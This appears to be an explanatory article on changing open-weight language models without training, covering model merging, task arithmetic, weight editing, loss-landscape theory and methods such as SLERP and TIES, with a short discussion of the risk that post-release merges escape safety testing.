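# Changing open-weight models without training: model merging and weight arithmetic

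## What counts as changing a model without training?

Model merging and weight arithmetic change a neural network by calculation instead of training. A trained network is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. People usually change these numbers by training, which runs data through the network and adjusts them in many small steps. With merging and weight arithmetic, people take the files of finished models, average them, subtract one from another or rewrite one part, and save the result as a new model. In *Model Merging*, Wolfe traces the idea to the mid-1990s, when researchers with several small networks for one problem found that they could average the networks' parameters instead of keeping every network and averaging the outputs. Interest grew sharply with large language models and with public collections of models descended from the same few ancestors.

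### Weights, checkpoints and training

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers, and most of them sit in rectangular grids called matrices. A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result on. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which is a stack of such layers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) count four matrices in each layer's attention module, which moves information between words, and two in its feed-forward module, which works on each word separately. Their running example is GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. A model's weights are saved in a checkpoint, a file or set of files, and anyone who has the checkpoint and the code to run it has the whole model. GPT-3's checkpoint takes up 350 gigabytes.

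A model gets its weights in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model. It starts with random weights and trains the network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next one. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the predictions, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. This is called gradient descent. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

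Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical articles, Japanese text or examples of refusing dangerous requests. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, it starts from the pretrained weights Φ₀ and ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The change ΔΦ is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model. Anyone with both checkpoints can compute it by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones, and much of what follows depends on that.

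Updating every weight of GPT-3 takes about 1.2 terabytes of memory. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, the subject of *LoRA*, needs less. The trainer freezes an original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W₀. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 (four numbers across on their narrow side) have about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer and got a file of 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. The user can then compute W₀ + BA once and store the sum as an ordinary matrix, or subtract BA to get the original back, so making the adapter takes training but adding or removing it does not.

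All of this requires access to the model's weight files. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. This omission is a serious obstacle to repeating the training, but it hardly matters for weight arithmetic, which needs only the weights.

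Anyone who downloads the checkpoint can run it on their own machine without monitoring. They can switch off any filter the developer shipped with it, change any weight, and publish the altered copy under a new name.

### Four kinds of change

A modification is training-free if it is made without gradient updates to the model's weights. Training-free methods fall into four kinds.

- Merging computes one model from the weights of two or more parent models, usually by some form of averaging. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, which describes the most widely known merging software, combined a medical model, Meditron-7B, with the chat version of Llama 2.
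- Layer stacking and expert assembly keep most of the numbers as they are and rearrange the parts. Goliath-120b is a tall model built from layers of existing ones; an assembled mixture-of-experts model keeps parts of several fine-tunes side by side, with a small router that picks among them.
- Task arithmetic adds, subtracts or scales a task vector, which is the ΔΦ of a fine-tune. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting change from the original, and saw toxic outputs fall from 4.8% to 0.8%.
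- A direct weight edit is a computed change to chosen matrices of one model, with no second parent. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, rewrote one matrix of GPT-2 XL so that the model placed Liberty Island in Scotland, and it went on to describe Loch Lomond as part of the surroundings.

The kinds overlap a little. For example, adding the task vectors of two fine-tunes to their base model is task arithmetic, but it also produces a merge. Task arithmetic has its own heading because it also allows subtracting a task vector to reduce a behavior, which averaging two models does not.

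Some related practices fall outside this definition. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets many weights to zero. Both can be done without training, but they are meant to make a model smaller while keeping its behaviour the same. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models without changing any checkpoint. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, sorts merging into five families, one of which is averaging successive checkpoints during pretraining. That family is excluded here because it is for developers who are already training a model, not for someone who has only downloaded one.

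### Where "training-free" stops

Researchers disagree on how strictly to define merging without training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining parameters "without additional training". Crisostomi allows "little or no optimization". The narrowest of these definitions is in *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), which limits training-free merging to methods that rely solely on the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. But one of its own examples ranks weights by Fisher information, which must be estimated from data. Since even the narrowest definition is not applied consistently, it is more useful to ask what each method uses besides checkpoints.

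Averaging models in proportions fixed in advance requires only their weights, but few people merge models this way. Adding task vectors needs neither data nor additional training, as Ilharco and colleagues say, but they chose how strongly to apply each vector by scoring the results on held-out validation data. In one experiment, they tried the task vectors of 427 public checkpoints in turn and kept whichever scored best.

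Other methods use data earlier, to set the proportions. Goddard and colleagues describe several that run sample data through the parent models and derive the proportions from the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. This requires only forward passes, which run a model without updating it, as in ordinary use. Fisher weighting comes slightly closer to training because it computes gradients to measure how much each weight matters, but it doesn't use gradient descent to update the weights.

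Merging by search is harder to classify. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) separates static merging, which follows fixed rules, from approaches that look for a good recipe by trial and selection. In the best-known example of the second kind, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models. Over 1,000 trials, an evolutionary algorithm proposed settings for the merge, scored the merged model on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, and used the scores to propose better settings. The merged models answered roughly a million problems in total, but the search took no gradient steps on any model's weights.

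Much of the improvement came from the search. With the same three parents and the same merging method, settings borrowed from a popular guide gave 35.2% on the Japanese test, against 52.0% for the evolved settings; the best parent alone scored 30.0%. The search was done "without training" in the sense that it used no gradients, but it still fitted the settings to data. Akiba and colleagues could not use the public training problems for the search because the mathematics models had already trained on them, which made the scores unreliable. The trials take so much computation that Crisostomi devotes a chapter to reducing it, by up to a factor of 50.

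ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, is a borderline case. It treats one matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table that takes a vector (a list of numbers) representing a subject and returns a vector carrying facts about that subject. To change a fact, ROME first runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averages the activations to get the input vector. It then uses a gradient search to find a new output vector that would make the model give the desired answer if the matrix produced it. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the model's weights stay frozen throughout. Finally, ROME uses a formula to calculate how to change the matrix so that it links the two vectors while disturbing its other associations as little as possible. The formula relies on statistics from 100,000 activation samples, gathered by running the model over Wikipedia text.

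ROME uses gradient descent on a single vector, but it changes the weights themselves in one calculation, so it counts as training-free by the definition above. It would also be reasonable to exclude it, though the practical difference from a gradient-free edit is small because the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor for a model of 1.5 billion weights.

The label "without training" does not fit a model that owes its quality to training done after assembly. A stacked model often comes out damaged, because its layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training. Stacking was only the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B, as Goddard and colleagues note, and its developers then trained the taller network further. Expert assembly can also depend on later training. MergeKit can set the router from the models' internal responses to example prompts, which takes only forward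 passes, or fill it with random numbers as a starting point for training.

| Kind of change | What it needs | Gradients anywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by a fixed recipe | Parents' checkpoints | No |
| Merging with proportions set from data | Checkpoints and sample data | Usually not; Fisher weighting computes them without updating weights |
| Merging with a searched recipe | Checkpoints, scored problems, many trial merges | No |
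| Layer stacking | One or more checkpoints | Only if repair training follows |
| Expert assembly | Several checkpoints, often example prompts | Only if someone trains the router or experts afterwards |
| Task arithmetic | A fine-tune and its base model, usually validation data | No |
| Direct weight edit, as in ROME | One checkpoint, sample text, the desired change | Yes, to find one vector; none on the weights |

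### Two different costs

The table covers what the person making the change must supply, but not what other people supplied years earlier. People discussing merging often fail to distinguish the two. When Song and Zheng write that practitioners can combine specialised abilities "at minimal cost", they mean the cost to the practitioner. That claim is fair, since Goddard and colleagues designed MergeKit to be able to run on a laptop with no graphics processor.

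A model made without training can still depend on extensive earlier training. Akiba and colleagues used no gradient training to make their Japanese mathematics model, but its Japanese parent had undergone continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens, which they estimated took more than 10,000 GPU hours. They could not have repeated that work even with the budget, because the developers had not published the training data, and the same was true of both parent mathematics models. Task arithmetic also depends on earlier training. The subtraction that made GPT-2 less toxic took almost no computing, but somebody first had to train a toxic GPT-2.

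A merge can be easy to make even when the original models were expensive to train, but its abilities depend on that training. Both costs matter for judging risk, because the cost of merging limits who can make a merge, and the developers' spending on training limits which models are available to merge.

### Changes after release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results apply only to the checkpoint tested. If a developer serves the model only from its own computers, it can fix problems discovered later. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company rolled back after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Beyond the Binary*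 (2026), a report on open-weight policy, also treats it as a basic fact that these models cannot be recalled.

A model can pass its tests and later, without further training, gain an ability from a fine-tune that did not exist when it was tested. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a capable outsider could extract from the weights, and they include model merging and model editing among the interventions that a worst-case analysis has to cover.

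The usual way to measure the worst case, though, is fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues define the extractable capability as what a well-resourced actor could get through fine-tuning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysis of harms under malicious fine-tuning. This may be enough, because fine-tuning on dangerous material could well be a stronger attack than any merge, and a test that covers it would then cover merging too. The worry is that a tester's fine-tuning run is limited by the tester's own data and budget, whereas a merge can draw on training that someone else paid for.

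Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and skill needed to fine-tune and serve the largest open-weight models mostly limit this risk to well-resourced actors. Weight arithmetic removes much of the fine-tuning barrier, but a merged model of that size still needs the same machines to run as its parent models.

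## Why can two models' weights be averaged at all?

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network that is no better than guessing, and small differences in training are enough to cause this. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random starting weights and on the same images, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations to them. Both copies learned the task, but mixing their weights raised error to the level of random guessing in every network tested except the smallest. Merged language models don't have to fail like this, since the Japanese mathematics merge in the previous section would then have scored close to zero.

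### The same function in a different order

Averaging two models' weights is difficult largely because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, a toy network might have one input x, two hidden units (the intermediate numbers in a layer) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the two units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight of 1.

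| Network | Incoming weight, unit 1 | Incoming weight, unit 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both compute the absolute value of x and differ only in which unit handles positive inputs. Averaging their weights produces a model that outputs zero for every input. Swapping B's two units before averaging makes B identical to A, so the averaged model also computes the absolute value of x.

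Reordering the units in a layer leaves a network's outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. This is called permutation symmetry. A permutation matrix P changes the layer's weights from W to PW, its offsets from b to Pb, and the next layer's weights from V to VPᵀ. Song and Zheng count (n!)ᴸ equivalent versions of a network with L hidden layers of n units each. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at 10^55,109. A training run ends up with one of these versions by chance, so the seventh unit of one network has no particular relation to the seventh unit of another.

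### Barriers on the straight line between two models

A model's loss measures how wrong its outputs are on some set of data. The loss landscape is the surface one gets by treating the weights as a position and the loss as the height at that position; a basin is a low region of it. Averaging two models picks a point on the straight line between their weights θ₁ and θ₂:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

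The plain average is α = ½. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line, minus the mean loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. In the toy example, the mixed network outputs 3·|2α − 1| when x = 3. With squared error as the loss, that gives 0 at both ends, 2.25 a quarter of the way along and 9 in the middle, so the barrier is 9. (Some papers subtract the loss of the worse model instead of the mean, so published barriers are not always comparable.)

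Low-loss paths usually exist between independently trained networks, but they are curved. They don't help with merging because, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out, weight averaging only uses points on the straight line between the two models' weights.

Frankle and colleagues then measured how much training two networks must share for error to stay low along the straight line between their weights. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies to the end with different data orders. They counted the copies as connected if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training before the split and VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, ResNet-50 needed 20% and Inception-v3 needed 16%. When they gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run regardless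 of when they split, the rise in error along the line was practically the same. This suggests that the benefit of splitting later doesn't come merely from giving the copies less time to drift apart.

### Aligning models that share no training

The alternative to shared training is to reorder one model's units afterwards to match the other's, as Git Re-Basin does. Its fastest version looks for the ordering of model B's units that brings B's weights closest to model A's. Finding the best reordering of all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It needs no data and usually finishes within a few minutes.

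Using this method, Ainsworth and colleagues connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, which nobody had done before. It worked only when the networks were unusually wide, and it failed early in training. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering can connect, so connectivity depends on the solutions ordinary training tends to find as well as on the architecture. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that in narrow networks, two different training algorithms can end in regions with a genuine barrier between them. To merge more than two models, Git Re-Basin aligns each model to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this mean may not lie in any basin and recommends merging in pairs instead.

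Reordering is not enough for transformers because they have many more symmetries, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. For instance, one can rotate the list of numbers that runs through all the layers, provided that every matrix reading from it or writing to it rotates too. One can also multiply an attention head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key matrix. By accounting for these symmetries as well, Theus and colleagues found low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models and between small vision transformers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both models instead of only one. They found a near-zero barrier for language models with 160 million weights, and small but real barriers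 for models with billions.

These results don't give someone with a laptop a way to merge unrelated models, because Li and Shen find their transformations by gradient descent on the loss of the mixed models, which is much closer to training than averaging is. The results are more useful as evidence about why averaging fails. If a change of coordinates removes most of the barrier, the two models had learned similar things and stored them differently. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports similar evidence from small networks, where the output stage of one network could read another's internal state with 95.8% accuracy after a rotation and 1.0% accuracy without it.

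### Why fine-tunes usually share a basin

Fine-tunes of one base model avoid most of this. Pretraining has already settled which unit does what, and fine-tuning tends not to change that. The fine-tunes also share nearly all of their training before they split, which is very late by Frankle and colleagues' measure. The comparison is not exact, because the copies in that work all learned the same task, while fine-tunes learn different ones.

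Distance matters too. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the plain average of two models:

L(average) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K is an upper limit on how sharply the landscape can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. If the distance halves, the worst possible damage falls to a quarter. Nobody has a useful estimate of K for a large language model, so the formula can't guarantee that a particular merge is safe, but it does explain why small changes are safer. A common ancestor helps here by keeping the distance between the weights small, though it isn't itself a term in the formula.

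Some papers claim more than the evidence supports. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents as a theorem that fine-tunes of one checkpoint stay in its basin, and derives linear connectivity from that. But the derivation assumes that the basin is roughly convex (a straight line between any two points in it stays inside), which is most of what needed to be proved.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. They randomly changed the weights of language models and found regions, or basins, in which performance stayed almost the same and outside which it collapsed. Pretraining creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later fine-tuning forms basins for specific ones, such as safety, mathematics and coding. Larger models have larger basins. In the worst directions, however, performance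 falls sharply at every model size, and fine-tuning meant to do damage moves the weights almost straight along those directions. A model that tolerates random changes to its weights may therefore not tolerate an equally large change that is deliberately chosen.

### What takes a fine-tune out of the basin

Sharing a base model does not guarantee that two models can be averaged. Ainsworth and colleagues cite 2022 work by Juneja and colleagues in which fine-tunes of the same model were not linearly connected. A high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, is a likely cause. One participant in the forum discussion *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm* argued that a large enough rate would amount to starting again from random weights. This must be true at the extreme, but it leaves open which rates are risky in ordinary fine-tuning. Long training is also risky because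 the weights have more time to move, but it doesn't always prevent a successful merge. The Japanese model that Akiba and colleagues used had gone through long continued pretraining, and it still merged well with two mathematics models from the same base.

The kind of training may matter more than the amount. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six methods. Plain supervised fine-tuning and two variants of it changed the weights in nearly the same direction. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added a different component but stayed in the basin. DPO, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, moved the weights in an unrelated direction and ran into a loss barrier. It also produced the best model, which scored 93.5% on a test of school mathematics against 87–88% for the others.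 This result is awkward for merging because the most useful fine-tune was also the hardest to average, though it comes from only one model and one dataset.

Models derived from different base models don't share a common arrangement of weights, even if their architectures are identical. If their matrices have different shapes, they can't be added directly, although Theus and colleagues' transformations can align models of different widths. Different tokenizers cause a problem that is easier to miss. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, and the model stores one row of weights per token. If row 500 stands for "river" in one model and for a comma in the other, averaging the rows mixes two unrelated meanings. The rows can be reordered to match, but many tokens may have no counterpart in the other model.

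### Does each task vector act only on its own task?

A low barrier means that the average still works. It doesn't explain why adding two task vectors should give a model both skills. The simplest explanation would be that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base model, τ is a task vector, and ∇f gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight. Functions of this form make up the tangent space at θ₀. If the approximation held, adding task vectors would add their effects on the output.

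Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. When they added the task vectors of eight image-classification tasks to the base model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%, but it reached only 57.1% when they applied the same vectors to the model's linear approximation. Task arithmetic therefore relies on parts of the network's behaviour that the linear approximation leaves out.

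Their own explanation is weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. They measured it by checking how often the model with both task vectors disagreed with the model that had only the relevant one. Disagreement was rare close to the base model and grew when they scaled the task vectors beyond their original size. They also showed that a common starting point is not enough. When they fine-tuned randomly initialised networks instead of pretrained ones, the separate networks averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, about chance, so disentanglement must come from pretraining. Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself can strengthen disentanglement, and it raised the eight-task score to 76.5%, but somebody who has only downloaded finished fine-tunes can't do that.

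*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that disentanglement describes successful task arithmetic without explaining its cause. The paper proves that a certain condition on the model is enough to produce disentanglement, and that the same condition would make weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Orthogonality can be measured and encouraged during training. The proof doesn't establish that this condition is why existing merges work.

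It is also doubtful how far this account applies to language models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that task arithmetic works on the early language models GPT-2 and T5, but their main evidence is about images, and their definition requires tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as photographs of cars and photographs of house numbers. A large part of why people merge language models is to combine both parents' skills on the same input, as when solving a mathematics problem written in Japanese. Disentanglement is a reason to expect that both skills will survive the merge, but not that they will work together on such a problem.

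### Do all networks share a subspace?

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that networks with the same architecture end up varying along the same few directions in weight space, largely regardless of their training data or starting weights. If so, common ancestry would matter much less for merging than everything above suggests.

Researchers collected over 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 Llama models. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices, subtracted the mean, and looked for the directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. In the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions were usually enough. They then rebuilt five vision transformers that weren't in the collection, using only 16 shared directions, and accuracy fell from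 91.3% to 87.8%.

The main objection is that most of these models are related. In a Hacker News thread opened by lukeplato (2025), one commenter observed that the 500 vision transformers were fine-tunes of a single base model, and asked whether their similarity was surprising. The Mistral adapters certainly share a base model. *CERSA* (2026), a paper on memory-efficient fine-tuning, supports this explanation. It reports that in a large vision transformer, the main directions of the fine-tuned weights were over 99.5% similar to those of the pretrained weights across its tasks. Another commenter raised permutation symmetry. Reordering a network's units changes the directions of its weights but not its function, so there is no reason to expect independently trained networks to share exact directions.

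Kaushik and colleagues have some evidence from unrelated models. They used shared directions to rebuild nine ResNet-50s that had been trained from scratch, and the rebuilt models reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. But nine is a small sample, and image networks of this type tend to learn similar edge-detecting filters whatever data they are trained on. They write that their theory doesn't prove universality, and *Position* (2026), a paper sympathetic to the idea, calls the evidence "still preliminary". For now, common ancestry explains the language-model results without a universal subspace.

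Even a truly universal subspace wouldn't guarantee good merges. In a merging experiment, Kaushik and colleagues kept 83.5% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy across eight tasks, against 68.0% for the best competing method. But their system stores separate coefficients for each task and uses that task's set when tested on it, whereas the competing methods must produce one fixed set of weights for all eight.

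### What to expect from real merges

The theory is good enough to give some expectations for the evidence on real merges:

- Fine-tunes of one base should survive plain averaging. Independently pretrained models should not, even with the same architecture, unless someone aligns them first.
- Damage should increase with the size of the weight changes. Methods such as TIES and DARE, which thin out task vectors before combining them, should help most where the changes conflict.
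- Larger models should merge with less damage. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' eight-task test, the combined model kept 76.5% of the separate models' accuracy with a smaller version of CLIP and 88.8% with the largest.
- Skills that apply to different inputs should coexist more easily than behaviours that compete over the same input, such as refusing a request and answering it.
- A low barrier should be a poor guide to rare behaviour. Loss is an average over some set of data, and a merge can keep a low loss on ordinary text while changing a great deal on the few prompts that a safety test is about.

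## How do the main merging methods work?

A merged model has one value for each weight, and the main merging methods differ in how they choose it when the parent models changed that weight differently. For example, suppose a base model has four weights. One fine-tune, A, changed them by τA = (0.8, −0.1, 0.4, 0), and another, B, changed them by τB = (−0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). A and B moved the first weight in opposite directions, only B moved the second very far, and both raised the third.

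### Averaging and model soups

The oldest method takes the mean of K models, weight by weight:

θ = (1/K)(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K)

Averaging the parents' weights is the same as adding the mean of their changes to the base, because the parents share a base. In the example, the mean change is (0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.05). Averaging needs no data, and it has no settings unless the user wants some parents to count more than others. It keeps the increase that A and B share on the third weight. The two changes nearly cancel on the first weight, and B's change to the second shrinks by more than half because A barely changed that weight. The mean change is also smaller overall than either parent's change, with a length (the square root of the summed squares) of 0.42, compared with 0.90 for A and 0.81 for B.

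The shrinkage does less harm when all the parents learned the same task. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions instead. They fine-tuned a CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet. The average of all 72, which they called a uniform soup, scored 79.97%, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%.

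A greedy soup did better, scoring 81.03% with 5 of the 72 models. The method starts with the best model on held-out data, tries adding the others one at a time in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the averaged model doesn't get worse. On five harder test sets, which included sketches and unusual photographs, the best single model averaged 47.83% and both soups passed 50%. With a much larger model, ViT-G, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 fine-tunes reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%.

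The greedy version works partly because it leaves out models that a loss barrier separates from the rest. Wortsman and colleagues saw such barriers mostly at high learning rates. The method needs scored examples, so they set aside about 2% of ImageNet's training images. The gains on text were smaller. With 32 fine-tunes per dataset, the language model T5 improved from 58.8 to 60.2 on a test of grammatical judgement, while BERT, an older language model, didn't improve on two of four datasets. These experiments are good evidence that averaging can refine one skill, but they don't test whether it can combine several.

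### Spherical interpolation (SLERP)

SLERP tries to correct the loss of length. Instead of moving along the straight line between two weight vectors v₀ and v₁, it moves along an arc:

slerp(t) = [sin((1−t)φ)/sin φ]·v₀ + [sin(tφ)/sin φ]·v₁

Here φ is the angle between the vectors, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how far along the arc the merge lies. Shoemake introduced the formula in 1985 for animating rotations, according to *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, 2025). SLERP is usually used on neural networks because a straight average of two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions can be very short (*Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, 2024). SLERP needs no data, and t is its only setting. In *SimMerge* (2026), for example, researchers applied it separately to each layer with t set to 0.5.

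At the halfway point the two coefficients are equal, and SLERP gives the plain average multiplied by 1/cos(φ/2), which changes its length but not its direction. The result is 41% longer than the average if the vectors are at right angles, and 0.4% longer if they are 10 degrees apart. People usually apply SLERP to whole weight vectors rather than task vectors. The whole weights of two ordinary fine-tunes are almost parallel because both consist mostly of the same base model, so the correction is tiny, and common implementations switch to straight averaging when the vectors are nearly parallel. So when a SLERP merge of two ordinary fine-tunes turns out well, the arc probably explains little of it.

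The task vectors in the example are about 121 degrees apart, and SLERP merges them into (0.31, 0.51, 0.61, 0.10). This is about twice the plain average, but the conflict between the task vectors still makes the first weight much smaller than it would otherwise be.

SLERP also takes only two models at a time. If A and B are merged equally, and the result is then merged equally with C, C has about twice the influence of either A or B. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) notes that the outcome can therefore depend on the merging order, and describes a version called Multi-SLERP that merges all the models at once.

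### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic lets the user choose the size of each change:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

θ₀ is the base model, and the λ's are scaling factors. Setting every λ to 1/n gives the plain average. Setting them all to 1 gives the full sum, which in the example is (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1). The second weight now keeps most of B's change, but the third overshoots both parents, because A and B each raised it and the sum counts both increases. A smaller λ reduces the overshoot along with everything else. Ilharco and colleagues recommend λ = 0.4 when there is no held-out data for tuning it.

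To test whether different skills could be added together, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including satellite pictures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Models made by adding two task vectors to the base kept, on average, 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. The task vectors were mostly close to right angles with one another, except those for related tasks, such as two datasets of digits. When two vectors are nearly at right angles, moving the model along one barely changes its position along the other. The researchers speculated that this is why the vectors interfere so little. The example of A and B is therefore harder than usual, since real task vectors rarely point so far apart.

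The results for text were more modest. Ilharco and colleagues searched through 427 public checkpoints and raised the average score of fine-tuned T5 models on four tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. They suspected that the learning rates used to train those checkpoints partly explained the small gain. In their image experiments, a higher learning rate reduced the merged model's performance more than that of the separate models.

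They also tried analogies. Suppose somebody wants a model that can tell positive from negative Yelp reviews but has only Amazon reviews with labels. They can compute

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The last two vectors come from fine-tuning on unlabelled reviews, and their difference is meant to capture how Yelp's writing differs from Amazon's. For the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% from fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest model, it added only 0.1 points. A similar calculation for images estimates a vector for sketched lions from the vectors for sketched dogs, photographed lions and photographed dogs. This gained 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples. Subtracting a vector to weaken a skill uses the same formula with a negative λ.

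### TIES: settling conflicts between signs

Task arithmetic still lets opposite changes cancel, and lets many tiny changes dilute one large one. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed to deal with both before adding anything. TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge) has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest k% of entries, ignoring sign, and setting the rest to zero.
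2. For each weight, add up the trimmed changes and take the sign of the total as the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign.

The user then adds the result to the base, multiplied by λ. With k = 50, so that each vector keeps two of its four entries, and λ = 1, the example works out like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
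| τA | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| τB | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| τA after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| τB after trimming | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES result | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

TIES preserves A's two large changes and B's largest one at full size, but discards B's second-largest. B lowered the first weight by 0.5 and the merge raises it by 0.8, so the merged weight ends up 1.3 away from B's value, twice as far as under plain averaging. If B's skill depended on that weight, the merge would weaken that skill. TIES also drops B's change to the third weight, even though A changed that weight in the same direction. The sign election considers only the size of the changes, and no step checks which change mattered more to the model's behaviour.

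The size of a weight change does seem to be a reasonable guide to how much it matters, though. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model performed about as well with only the largest 20% of its changes as with all of them. Flipping the signs of those large changes ruined performance, while flipping the signs of the small ones hardly affected it.

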